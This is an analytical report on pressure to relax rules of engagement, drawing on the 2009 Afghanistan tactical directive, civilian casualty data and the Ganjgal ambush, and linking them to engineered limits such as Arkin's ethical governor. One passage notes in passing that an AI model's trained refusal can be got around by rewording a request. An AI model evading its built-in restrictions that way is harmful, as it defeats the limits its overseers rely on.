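# Wartime pressure to loosen rules of engagement, and what it suggests about limits built into military AI

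## Rules of engagement and how they can be built into machines

Rules of engagement are orders that tell an armed force when, where, against whom and how it may use force. Nearly every modern military issues them. They may be stricter than the law of war, the international law on the conduct of hostilities (also known as the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law), but never looser. Governments and commanders often make them stricter for strategic or political reasons, and in wartime soldiers and politicians often press for the extra restrictions to be dropped. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq left a long record of that pressure. This record now matters to engineers too, because armed forces are buying weapons and AI systems with built-in restrictions, and someone will have to decide whether to keep those restrictions when a war is going badly.

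### The legal minimum

Three principles of the law of war govern most decisions about a strike. Distinction requires each side to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting become lawful targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian death, injury or damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The principle of precautions in attack requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to take every feasible step, including in their choice of weapon, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states all three principles in nearly these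 terms.

These rules set no numerical limits. To judge whether civilian harm would be "excessive", a commander must weigh it against the expected military advantage, although the two share no unit, and must do so before the strike, on incomplete information. It can therefore be lawful to order a strike that the commander foresees will kill civilians. An update to the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* described a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also affirmed that commanders may act fast, on good-faith assessments of what they know at the time. The legal minimum constrains commanders but leaves a lot to their judgement.

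### What a restrictive rule adds

Rules of engagement are based on national policy and the needs of the mission as well as law, according to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook for military lawyers. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to keep a conflict from escalating. A commander may limit troops on a training exercise abroad to self-defence, so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a combat mission.

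National authorities authorise rules of engagement, as can the governing body of an organisation such as the UN, with its members' agreement. In the United States, the secretary of defense approves a standing set, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, issues it. The Department of Defense (2023) released parts of the 2005 text under the Freedom of Information Act. Commanders at each level below then tailor the rules to their theatre and mission. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* compares the result to a Russian nesting doll, in which the card in a soldier's pocket fits inside the immediate commander's rules, and those fit inside the next commander's, through as many as nine levels.

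A subordinate commander may tighten the rules but may not permit what a superior has forbidden, so a unit that wants more freedom has to ask for it. A US commander who tightens rules that the secretary approved must report the change up to the secretary.

In this report, a restrictive rule is one that forbids some force the law of war would allow. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a model rulebook that any country can use, gives several examples. A commander may forbid attacks that would foreseeably cause collateral damage, or those expected to cause a specified number of civilian casualties or any casualties among a specified group, such as children. The commander may also order a unit to disable a target instead of destroying it, or allow the unit to use a rule only with a named superior's approval.

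Nearly every dispute about rules of engagement concerns this gap between the legal minimum and the more restrictive rule. At a Pentagon briefing on 2 March 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, promised "no stupid rules of engagement", referring to rules he had the power to change. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* compares his remark with US practice. Human Rights Watch replied on the day of the briefing, in *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), that such rules must always accord with the laws of war. The two positions are compatible on paper, because a secretary can loosen the rules to the legal minimum but no further.

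Rulebooks also differ over what happens when no rule covers a case. The US standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless someone has restricted it. Under the Sanremo handbook, commanders who find no rule on a subject must assume that they have no authority beyond self-defence. Human officers can work under either convention and telephone headquarters when in doubt, but a programmer has to choose one for the machine.

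### Why self-defence survives every restriction

Staff officers write mission orders in advance and at a distance, so they cannot foresee every ambush. International law and the domestic law of all nations also recognise a right to use force against an actual or imminent attack, whatever the mission. Rules of engagement therefore distinguish force used in self-defence from force used to accomplish the mission, which a government may limit as it likes. Under the US standing rules, unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent (roughly, the threat of imminent force). Even the 2009 tactical directive in Afghanistan, which restricted air strikes on residential compounds, made an exception for self-defence.

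Rules of engagement generally preserve self-defence, with some exceptions. US rules firmly preserve it for units, but unit commanders may limit individual self-defence by their own members, so a soldier may have to hold fire on an officer's order. Cole and colleagues record that some other countries also let higher authority limit the self-defence of whole units.

The line between self-defence and mission accomplishment is also not always clear, according to the US Army chapter, which defines "imminent" so that it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". A force that interprets imminence broadly can do in self-defence much of what a restrictive rule forbids.

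### Arkin's ethical governor

An engineered limit is a restriction that hardware, software or a trained model applies, so it does not depend on a person choosing to obey it. The weapon need not be autonomous. A crewed aircraft, for example, can have an engineered limit in its fire-control system. It helps that the definition does not rely on the term "autonomous weapons", because Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means.

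Rules of engagement already partly resemble software. The Sanremo handbook includes a model targeting checklist of ten yes-or-no questions, and a wrong answer to any of six leads to the instruction "do not attack". Three of the questions concern orders: whether the unit has authority to attack, whether the objective is on a no-strike or restricted list, and whether the unit's directives permit any collateral damage. The other seven follow the law of war.

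Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an "ethical governor" for armed robots with funding from the US Army Research Office. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents the design and a working prototype in simulation. The governor is named after James Watt's mechanical device for keeping a steam engine within safe bounds. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. If a proposed shot fails its tests, the governor blocks the shot or substitutes an acceptable alternative, and notifies the operator.

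Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the tests in order:

1. The system has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and a human has accepted responsibility.
2. The system has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies, meaning that the mission's rules of engagement require an attack on this kind of target.
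5. A search through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions finds a combination that is likely to destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians.

Each prohibition or obligation is a data record with a plain-language description, the rule's origin (law of war or rules of engagement), a logical formula, and a field that marks the rule as active or inactive. For example, the ban on attacking cultural property is written as "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark". If both conditions are true, the prohibition applies and the weapon does not fire.

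Some rules of engagement enter the design as prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks outside the mission's boundaries. The rest are the obligations in test 4, which make the design stricter than ordinary practice because the robot leaves a lawful target alone unless an order requires the attack. This decides the programmer's choice between the US and Sanremo conventions in favour of holding fire.

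The design stores the law of war and the standing rules in a long-term memory, and changing them takes special permission from two people. Operators load the rules for each mission into a short-term memory. This split is sensible because mission rules change more than the Geneva Conventions do. But it means the design protects the legal minimum much better than it protects a commander's restrictive rules for a mission, and the restrictive rules are the ones people in a war want to loosen.

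In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted area but could not attack because the cemetery was protected. In another, it found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, though the people in the taxi might have died. A table of hypothetical values set the acceptable harm according to each target's military necessity, scored from 1 to 5. A score of 1 permitted no collateral damage, 2 permitted low damage and 5 permitted high damage. In a fielded weapon, whoever controlled the table could loosen the system by moving a class of targets from 2 to 5, without changing any prohibition.

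The design also depends heavily on test 2, because a governor that receives the wrong label for a target will apply its rules to false information. Arkin and colleagues assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately, but conceded that this was not yet possible in most situations when they wrote.

### Where a human may override the governor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a design that makes it much easier for an operator to stop a robot from firing than to make it fire against a prohibition. An operator can stop it alone and at once. Making it fire requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The screen lists and explains each rule the shot would violate, and the operator has to check them off one by one. The system then reports the override to military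 lawyers and to international authorities. Even with these safeguards, the paper suggests that it "may be wise to omit" the override to fire "entirely from the design", which would leave a machine that can err only on the side of not firing.

Their case for having an override comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allows that a statesman facing imminent catastrophe may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt. But Walzer also describes a slower process, in which the urgency of the cause gradually erodes the rules. Two keys and a checklist protect fairly well against one person's bad decision during a mission, but much less well against a headquarters that rewrites the mission's rules between flights, because that requires no override.

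### A strike rule as a logical test

The rule below and its numbers are invented for illustration. It has the general form of a restrictive rule on air strikes, written so that a machine could apply it.

```
PERMIT STRIKE =
    target identified
    AND NOT on the no-strike list
    AND expected civilian deaths ≤ N
    AND (friendly troops in contact OR approval from rank k)
```

If a strike is expected to kill more than N civilians, the request must go to a more senior commander. N is called the casualty cut-off value. A strike that no friendly unit urgently needs requires approval from an officer of rank k or higher. Suppose a headquarters sets N at 3 and k at brigadier general, and counts a target as identified at 90% certainty. A drone crew asks to hit a mortar team in a walled compound.

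| Condition | Setting | The request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target identified | at least 90% | 94% | true |
| Not on the no-strike list | list of protected sites | compound not listed; a listed clinic is 350 metres away | true |
| Expected civilian deaths | N = 3 | 2 | true |
| Friendly troops in contact | yes or no | nearest patrol is 6 km away and not under fire | false |
| Approval from rank k | brigadier general | a colonel has approved | false |

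One of the last two conditions must be true. Neither is, so the whole test fails and the weapon does not fire.

If a brigadier general now approves the request, the strike goes ahead and the rule has worked as intended. But the headquarters could also loosen the rule itself, and any of the possible edits would take seconds. It could change k to colonel, or delete the final bracket, much as the United States dropped its proximity requirement in Afghanistan in 2017. Had the planners expected five deaths, raising N from 3 to 5 would have removed that obstacle too. Lowering the certainty threshold would let through more doubtful targets, and might attract the least notice because it looks like a technical adjustment.

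The formula leaves out proportionality, among other things. A strike that would kill two civilians to destroy something of trivial military value passes the test on N and may still be unlawful, while a strike that would kill ten may be lawful if the military advantage is large enough. N is a policy number, and a human still has to make the legal judgement.

The other is self-defence. As written, the test would rule out a strike expected to kill four civilians even if a platoon were about to be overrun, and no US commander could accept that. Adding "OR unit self-defence" to the whole expression fixes this, but somebody then has to decide when that input is true, using a definition of imminence that the drafters left open. Setting it to true overrides every other condition in the formula. Arkin's group could avoid part of this problem because a robot has no life to protect and needs no self-defence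 claim of its own, but they still allowed it to defend soldiers under attack.

### Four kinds of engineered limit

The strike rule above is an **adjustable setting**, meaning a value, list or switch in software that an authorised user can change. Such a setting can express fine distinctions and suits rules that should vary between missions. Its strength depends entirely on who has permission to change it and whether anyone reviews the changes. It restrains a commander under pressure little more than a written order would, although it does bind the crew below.

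A **hardware block** is a physical feature that prevents an action, such as an interlock that keeps a firing circuit open until two people turn keys, or the absence of a component the action needs. Loosening it requires rebuilding or replacing equipment, which takes time, parts and access. But hardware blocks are crude, since a circuit can enforce a range limit or require a second key but cannot estimate civilian deaths.

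A **refusal trained into a model** is a restriction that a developer creates by training an AI model to decline certain requests, such as requests to select human targets. The restriction is spread across the model's numerical parameters, so no one can remove it by editing a single number or deleting a line of code. Removing it usually means training the model further or replacing it, though a user may also get around it by rewording the request. Nobody can confirm what the rule covers by reading the parameters. Arkin and colleagues kept this sort of machine learning out of their governor because they wanted explicit rules that an operator could inspect and correct.

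Finally, a supplier can write limits into **contract terms backed by technical control**. The contract alone would not count as an engineered limit, because a customer can breach it. It becomes one when the supplier controls something the customer needs to operate, such as a network connection, a software licence or the servers that run a model, and can withhold it. An armed force that owns the equipment and has the right engineers can in principle loosen the other three kinds of limit itself. A company outside the chain of command controls this fourth kind, so a commander who wants the limit removed has to persuade the company, compel it or find another supplier.

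## What the 2009 tactical directive in Afghanistan restricted

On 2 July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal ordered his troops to stop bombing Afghan houses except under narrow conditions. He had taken command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan until 2014, a few weeks earlier. He issued the order as a tactical directive, which supplements the rules of engagement with instructions on how a force should use its weapons in a theatre.

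The war was going badly. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, quote ISAF's count of "complex" attacks, which combined several kinds of weapon or involved more than twenty insurgents. These rose by 152% between the first five months of 2008 and the same months of 2009. McChrystal thought ISAF was losing partly because of its firepower, although it would have been natural to ask for more freedom to use it.

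### The air strikes and the earlier directives

Afghan and international forces together killed 828 civilians in 2008, up from 629 in 2007, according to the *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2008* (2009) by UNAMA, the UN's mission in Afghanistan. International forces caused most of these deaths, since they carried out the air strikes that killed 552 of the civilians. UNAMA did not divide the total between Afghan and international forces, because many operations were joint and witnesses often could not tell which force had fired. Some later accounts, including an article by General David Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda that the ICRC reprints, blame international forces alone for all 828 deaths.

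ISAF had already issued directives to reduce these deaths in 2007 and 2008. The US military's 2010 Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Type Investigations quotes at length, compares them with McChrystal's 2009 directive. All three dealt with air strikes and indirect fire (mainly artillery and mortars) on the walled compounds where most rural Afghans live.

| Directive | ISAF commander | When troops could use air strikes or indirect fire on a compound |
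|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Dan McNeill | They faced fire or an imminent threat from the compound, and had no other way to protect the force and accomplish the mission |
| September 2008 | David McKiernan | They had no other way to protect the force; accomplishing the mission was no longer a sufficient reason |
| July 2009 | Stanley McChrystal | They were under effective fire and had no other way to save coalition lives, after considering every alternative, including withdrawal |

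Each directive was a little tighter than the one before, and the last two each followed a disaster.

The first was at Azizabad, a village in Herat province, on the night of 21–22 August 2008. US and Afghan troops went there in pursuit of a Taliban commander, got into a firefight and called in a gunship and a drone, which attacked for two to three hours. The coalition initially said it had killed 30 militants and no civilians. Days later, US officials conceded five civilian deaths. UNAMA counted 92, including 62 children. A US inquiry under Brigadier General Michael Callan eventually accepted that more than thirty civilians had died, but called allegations that the troops had broken the rules of engagement or the law of war "unsubstantiated", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Human Rights Watch (2009) called the inquiry "deeply flawed". If Callan was right, the rules then in force allowed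 a strike that killed dozens of villagers, which is an argument for changing them.

General McKiernan issued a revised tactical directive on 2 September 2008. Air strikes killed fewer civilians in October, but on 3 November a strike in Kandahar province hit a wedding party and killed 37 people. Deaths from air strikes fell again in December, though the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) could not tell whether the directive or the winter was the cause.

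The second disaster came on 4 May 2009 at Gerani (also spelled Garani or Granai), a village in Farah province. Afghan police and soldiers had gone in to fight a large Taliban force, against the advice of a US Marine commander who wanted a few days to plan. Marines came to help them and called for close air support, meaning air attack on enemies near friendly ground troops. CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Investigation into Civilian Casualties in Farah Province, Afghanistan* (2009), the summary of an inquiry by the US headquarters for the region, describes the air strikes that followed. Fighter jets made four strikes in daylight, with the ground commander watching, and killed no civilians. After dark, a B-1B bomber made three more, each on a group of adults whose movements looked military from the air. The second group had gone into buildings about 1,130 metres from the coalition troops, and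 the third was moving away from the troops. Neither the bomber crew nor the ground commander could tell whether civilians were already inside the buildings that the last two strikes destroyed.

Nobody knows how many died. The US inquiry put civilian deaths at about 26 but did not rule out more. UNAMA counted 64, and Stars and Stripes (2009) reported counts of 97 by Afghanistan's human rights commission and up to 140 by the Afghan government.

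The CENTCOM inquiry found that all seven strikes complied with the law of war, but that the three by the B-1B did not follow all of the guidance in the commander's directive. It judged that this failure had probably caused the civilian deaths. Had the troops followed the directive, it would probably have saved people whom the law of war did not protect. But the ground commander had judged the first two groups an imminent threat, and the 2008 directive still allowed action to protect the force. The inquiry recommended immediate retraining and clearer guidance covering self-defence as well as planned operations.

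### What the released text says

Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, called for McKiernan's resignation within days of the Farah strikes, citing a need for "fresh thinking". McKiernan's replacement, McChrystal, was willing to use force. From 2004 to 2008 he had run the command whose special operations units hunted insurgent leaders in Iraq. Early in his time at ISAF, he defended his troops' accounts of several incidents against Afghan allegations, then found that the accounts were wrong and had to apologise.

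The directive is classified, but ISAF released parts of it, which the ICRC teaching case reproduces. The released text contains more argument than rules. McChrystal gives the aim of the war as winning the support of the population. ISAF would win by separating insurgents from the people, not by the number of Taliban it killed. "The Taliban cannot militarily defeat us", he wrote, "but we can defeat ourselves." He argued that civilian deaths turned people against ISAF, so a unit could win a firefight and leave the force worse off.

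The directive gives law and morality only half a sentence: "While this is also a legal and a moral issue ...". McChrystal probably chose this emphasis because soldiers who had lost friends were more likely to accept a restriction that would help them win. But it also makes the restriction depend on a theory about a particular kind of war. Felter and Shapiro, who support the directive, accept this. They argue that civilian casualties in a conventional war between states do little to stop an army from massing its firepower and taking ground, whereas in a counterinsurgency the army needs information and cooperation from the people it might bomb. A commander who stops believing the theory, or who is fighting a different kind of war, loses the directive's main reason for restraint, though the moral reason remains.

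McChrystal concedes in the directive that restraint "entails risks to our troops". He asks leaders to reduce that risk where they can, but says that a hostile population would be far more dangerous. A later section takes up the factual question of whether he was right.

The operative clauses follow.

The directive required leaders at all levels to "scrutinize and limit" the use of close air support against residential compounds and other places where it was likely to kill civilians. They had to weigh the gain from a strike against civilian casualties that would make the mission harder in the long run. This went beyond the law's proportionality test because McChrystal also counted the damage to the campaign, so the directive could rule out a strike that passed the legal test.

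The directive allowed troops to use air-delivered weapons and indirect fire on compounds "only under very limited and prescribed conditions". The released version omits those conditions for operational security, presumably because Taliban fighters who knew them could plan around them.

A note in the directive says that it does not stop commanders from protecting their troops' lives when no other options would counter the threat. ISAF deleted the list of those options from the public version. The note therefore lets commanders bomb a compound in self-defence, but only as a last resort.

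Under the directive, Afghan forces should always be the ones to enter an Afghan home, with the support of local authorities and regard for local sensitivities about women.

The directive barred ISAF troops from entering or firing on mosques and other religious or historical sites except in self-defence, and it required Afghan forces to carry out any searches.

The deletions make it hard for an outsider to judge how restrictive the directive was. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study supplies some of the missing detail, including the conditions in the table above. An official example in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) shows what those conditions meant in practice. If Taliban fighters took cover in a compound, the unit could break contact and wait them out instead of calling for an air strike. The same officials said that the directive did not depart from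 past practice. That was nearly true of the written orders, given what McKiernan had already ordered, but a soldier used to calling in aircraft would have noticed the difference.

### Reliance on judgement and "courageous restraint"

A programmer with a map of the sites and a definition of self-defence could fairly easily turn the mosque clause into a rule like the strike formula in the previous section. The clause on close air support would be much harder to encode, because it tells leaders to weigh considerations without giving thresholds. McChrystal intended this. "I cannot prescribe the appropriate use of force for every condition", he wrote, and he expected the force to "internalize" his intent instead. He called this a cultural shift that had to reach the most junior soldiers.

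An order like that can cover situations its author never imagined, but it depends on each officer in the chain explaining it well. Felter, a retired colonel who ran ISAF's counterinsurgency advisory team, told Type Investigations that the directives left "some gray area" and that commanders read them differently. McChrystal told Felter and Shapiro that the troops who understood the policy best had been in one area long enough to know the people there. Other troops resented it, and their complaints led to a revision in 2010.

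ISAF also issued new guidance on driving, counterinsurgency and escalation of force (the steps, such as warning signals, that a soldier takes before shooting at someone who approaches). In all these documents, ISAF asked soldiers for what became known as "courageous restraint", which meant accepting some extra danger and holding fire, or using less force than the rules permitted, because civilians might be hit.

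Felter and Shapiro give an example from Garmsir, a district of Helmand province, in January 2010. A crowd that believed Americans had defaced a Koran threw rocks and bricks at a cordon of US Marines, and several Marines suffered concussion. The Marines did not use more force, though their rules of engagement would have justified it, and the crowd went home after learning that the Taliban had planted the rumour. In the following months, the battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely through tips from local people. The case illustrates the theory well, but one battalion's experience is not enough to establish that restraint caused the tips.

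Armies reward aggression under fire, so ISAF's leaders looked for a way to reward restraint. The advisory team wrote that "sometimes the most effective bullet is the bullet not fired". Nick Carter, the British major general who commanded ISAF in the south, proposed a medal for troops who showed restraint in combat. The idea gained little support within ISAF, and the medal was never created.

### The effect on civilian casualties

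NATO published its first figures within two months. Coalition forces had killed 19 civilians between the start of July and late August 2009, against 151 in roughly the same weeks of 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New U.S. tactics said to reduce Afghan civilian deaths*. An ISAF spokesman estimated that troops now used close air support in about 10% of major clashes, down from 30–40%. If that estimate is roughly right, the troops had changed their behaviour a great deal. The comparison of deaths is less informative, because the 2008 period included Azizabad and a July air strike on another wedding party, which killed 47 people by UNAMA's count. The 2009 period also ended about a week before the worst strike of that year.

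That strike came on 4 September in Kunduz province, where Taliban fighters had hijacked two fuel tankers and got them stuck in a riverbed. The fighters invited villagers to take the fuel. German officers ordered an air strike, and US jets bombed the tankers with the crowd around them. UNAMA counted 74 civilian dead. The directive's strictest clause covered residential compounds, so it did not apply to the riverbed. ISAF responded by redefining "troops in contact", the condition that lets a unit call for urgent air support, because units were claiming self-defence when it did not apply. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study remarks that ISAF's guidance "chased" its worst incidents in this way.

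Felter and Shapiro use a better measure that accounts for the amount of fighting. They divide the number of civilians ISAF killed or wounded by the number of combat incidents, and average the result over four weeks. The ratio fell from about 0.04 before the directive, or one civilian casualty for every 25 incidents, to about 0.02 afterwards, or one for every 50. Combat incidents increased that summer, which could have lowered the ratio by itself. But the same ratio for casualties caused by insurgents stayed at about 0.15 throughout, so the extra fighting probably does not explain the fall.

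They also report that casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28% in the year after McChrystal's directives, and deaths from air attacks by more than a third. These percentages match the calendar-year death counts in UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* (2010). Deaths caused by pro-government forces fell 28%, from 828 in 2008 to 596 in 2009, and deaths from air strikes fell 35%, from 552 to 359. If the claim is based on those counts, the "year after" is calendar year 2009, half of which came before the directive.

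The directive also came too late to have started the fall in the ratio. McChrystal signed it on 2 July 2009, and Felter and Shapiro date the start of the fall to late May. They attribute the fall to the ISAF commander, who they say began at that point to stress civilian casualties as a threat to the mission, but McChrystal did not take command until mid-June. Some of the early drop may be an artefact of the averaging, since the Farah strikes would have dropped out of the four-week average at about the end of May, but some may be real. CENTCOM's *Report points to irregularities in Farah air strike incident* (2009) quotes the Pentagon's press secretary on 8 June as saying that US forces had already tightened their rules for close air support.

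He also said that civilian casualties were down 40% since the start of the year, and Gates had cited a similar figure in May, according to the Department of Defense. That would put most of the improvement before McChrystal, and even before Farah, but UN figures do not support it. The UN blamed coalition forces for about 30% of the more than 1,000 civilian deaths in the first half of 2009, or a little over 300. It had blamed pro-government forces for 384 deaths in the first seven months of 2008, at least 64 of them in July, which leaves no more than 320 for the first half of that year, about the same as in 2009. Nearly all of the fall between 2008 and 2009 was in the second half of the year, which had more than 500 deaths in 2008 and about 300 in 2009, even with Kunduz included. This rough calculation is better evidence for a real change in mid-2009 than the 28% figure is.

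The directive was one of several possible causes of the fall in civilian deaths caused by ISAF. In the same few weeks, ISAF got a new commander, Washington was demanding fewer civilian deaths, and President Hamid Karzai was making them an issue in his re-election campaign. The directive's wording alone is unlikely to have made the difference, because similar wording had failed in 2007 and 2008. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the US Joint Staff, credits a combination of consistent pressure from ISAF's leaders, better training and better guidance. McChrystal seems to have agreed, since he told the Joint Civilian Casualty Study team that a directive would achieve little unless commanders kept insisting on it. The fall lasted under two more commanders, who kept up the policy and refined it. War on the Rocks'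 *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* puts the reduction in civilian deaths caused by ISAF at 69% by 2012.

Afghan civilians as a whole were not safer in 2009. UNAMA recorded 2,412 civilian deaths that year, 14% more than in 2008, because insurgents killed 1,630 people, up from 1,160. Felter and Shapiro suggest that the directive may have contributed to this increase, since limits on ISAF's firepower also protected the Taliban. This is plausible, but the effect was probably small. Suicide attacks and improvised bombs caused 1,054 of those deaths, and insurgents planting roadside bombs are not usually inside a house that an airstrike could have destroyed.

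## How complaints from the field changed the directive

Complaints about McChrystal's directive reached Congress within weeks. John Bernard, a retired Marine first sergeant in Maine, had a son fighting in Helmand province who told him by phone that commanders were refusing requests for fire. Bernard started writing to his representatives in July 2009, and CBS News' *Fallen Marine's Father Wants Change In Afghanistan* reports that he got little response. A new ISAF commander promised the Senate that he would look hard at the troops' concerns, and he replaced the directive thirteen months after McChrystal issued it.

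The troops had real grievances, but some of the rules they complained about were stricter than anything in the directive. The battle that became the best-known case against McChrystal shows the difference.

### The battle of Ganjgal

At dawn on 8 September 2009, about 90 Afghan soldiers and border policemen moved up a valley towards Ganjgal, a village in Kunar province near the Pakistani border. About a dozen US Marine and Army trainers went with them. The village elders had publicly disavowed the Taliban, and the Afghans planned to search the village and then meet the elders. The mission had no aircraft of its own, but planners had assured the trainers that air cover would be five minutes away.

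Insurgents were waiting in the village and on the slopes around it. Estimates of their number run from about 60 to at least 200. They opened fire at about 5:30 with machine guns, mortars, rocket-propelled grenades and recoilless rifles. Jonathan Landay, a McClatchy Newspapers reporter, was with the trainers, and Long War Journal reproduced much of his account the next day. At 5:50 Army Captain William Swenson, who trained the border police, began radioing for helicopters or artillery and was told that no helicopters were available. At 6:05 he and a Marine officer decided to pull back and asked for smoke shells to hide the retreat. The artillery had only white phosphorus shells, which make smoke but also burn, and these did not arrive until about 6:40. Helicopters came half an hour later.

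Three Marines, Michael Johnson, Edwin Johnson and Aaron Kenefick, died in the valley, along with James Layton, a Navy medic, eight Afghan soldiers and policemen, and an Afghan interpreter. Kenneth Westbrook, an Army sergeant, died of his wounds in October. Swenson and a Marine corporal, Dakota Meyer, went back into the ambush to recover the wounded and the dead, and both later received the Medal of Honor.

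Swenson's requests had gone to the operations centre of Task Force Chosin, a battalion of the 10th Mountain Division at Forward Operating Base Joyce. Landay wrote that commanders refused artillery "citing new rules to avoid civilian casualties", although the trainers repeatedly told them that the targets were not near the village. Swenson told Army investigators much the same within days, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Oversight Review* (2013), a later inquiry into the handling of his medal. He said the operations centre had told him that civilians and their buildings were too close, and that he thought the directive had made leaders reluctant to approve difficult fire missions.

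An Army colonel and a Marine colonel investigated and blamed the battalion's leaders. McClatchy obtained the executive summary in February 2010, and Truthout carries McClatchy's report under the title *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*. The base commander was on leave and his deputy was elsewhere. The two majors next in seniority were in and out of the operations centre, and left a captain from the night shift in charge for more than four hours after the shooting started. The artillery fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and then nothing from 6:39 a.m. until 4:15 p.m.

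One of the majors said he refused more artillery fire because he did not know where the friendly troops were, the targets were close to the village, the radio calls were garbled, and some requests were inaccurate or incomplete. The investigators accepted that crowded radio channels might explain some confusion, but not more than nine hours without artillery.

Another officer refused to divert a helicopter gunship that was minutes away, because the request had not come through his brigade headquarters and the aircraft was supporting another operation. The investigators called the refusal "technically correct on procedural grounds" and "devastating in its consequences". They thought it highly probable that the three Marines and the medic died during the delay. The two majors also decided not to send a relief force.

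*Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010) reports that the sergeant handling fire support and an Air Force controller at the base both tried to help early in the fight, but officers above them overruled them. It also quotes the investigators' finding of "an apparent lack of commitment to support partner units", meaning that the battalion did less for attached trainers than for its own soldiers. The Army reprimanded three officers. The investigators considered and rejected the directive as an explanation for the missing artillery, although officers in the battle believed it was the reason.

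They were mostly right. The directive's self-defence exception surely covered men who could not retreat without smoke. A rule about civilian casualties also does not explain why an officer insisted on the proper channel for a helicopter request, or why no relief force set out. But the major gave "proximity to the village" as one of his reasons, and McChrystal had told officers to worry about exactly that kind of thing. The directive may well have influenced the major even though it did not bind him.

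Another possibility is that the staff feared shelling their own side. *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) argues for this, and the major's other three reasons fit it well. The post retells a story from Iraq in 2008 in which a fire support officer repeatedly checked the coordinates of a mosque before a planned air strike. Headquarters called off the strike, and he then watched troops clear a different mosque.

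Swenson's own evidence also complicates the case against McChrystal. He said that this operations centre had failed to provide timely fire before, that he had received faster support from Afghan forces, and that after the battle Task Force Chosin "started using fires more liberally". McChrystal had not relaxed the directive in the meantime, so if Swenson was right, the directive had already allowed the battalion to fire more.

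### The campaign at home

Taliban fighters killed Bernard's son Joshua in Helmand on 14 August. Three weeks later the Associated Press published photographs of him dying, against the wishes of his father and of Robert Gates, the defence secretary, and reporters began calling John Bernard. On 15 September, a week after Ganjgal, Senator Susan Collins of Maine asked Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to examine Bernard's concerns. She summarised his view as being that reducing Afghan deaths was a commendable aim but put Americans at far greater risk (Bangor Daily News, 2009). Bernard's own letter was angrier, and in it he called the rules "disgraceful, immoral and fatal" (Stars and Stripes, 2009).

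Bernard started a blog called "Let Them Fight or Bring Them Home" to reach people who could "ratchet up the pressure". He objected to the whole strategy of protecting the population, and he believed that Afghans working with the Marines had tipped off his son's killers. That is different from claiming that his son died because an air strike was refused. In November, Marine Corps Times ran the families' complaints under the headline "Caution Killed My Son", which obscured the difference.

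On 18 February 2010 the New York Times published an opinion article by Lara Dadkhah, an analyst at a defence consulting company, who used Ganjgal as an example. Common Dreams (2010), which attacked the newspaper for printing it, quotes her claim that concern about civilian casualties had "all but grounded" air support. She exaggerated, because troops still used close air support in some major clashes, but by ISAF's own estimate the share of major clashes in which they used it had dropped steeply.

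In March, Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina cited the Marine Corps Times story in the House and said he would ask for hearings, because troops "can only shoot at certain times to defend themselves" (Congressional Record, 2010). Dan Burton of Indiana then called for a war with "no holds barred". Neither mentioned the findings on Ganjgal, which had been public for nearly a month.

Jones supported a resolution to withdraw from Afghanistan, while Burton wanted to fight harder. Complaints about the rules suited both men, which probably helped the complaints spread. Neither man needed to know much about the rules to complain about them. Jones had asked a retired general to explain them, and admitted to the House that the general's reply had not really addressed his question.

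### Why the findings changed few minds

Landay reported both the refusals at Ganjgal and the investigation that explained them, so the difference in how widely the two stories spread had little to do with which reporters cared. He published the first within a day, after coming under fire himself, and included what the trainers said over the radio. The second came five months later and relied on an executive summary with the names blacked out.

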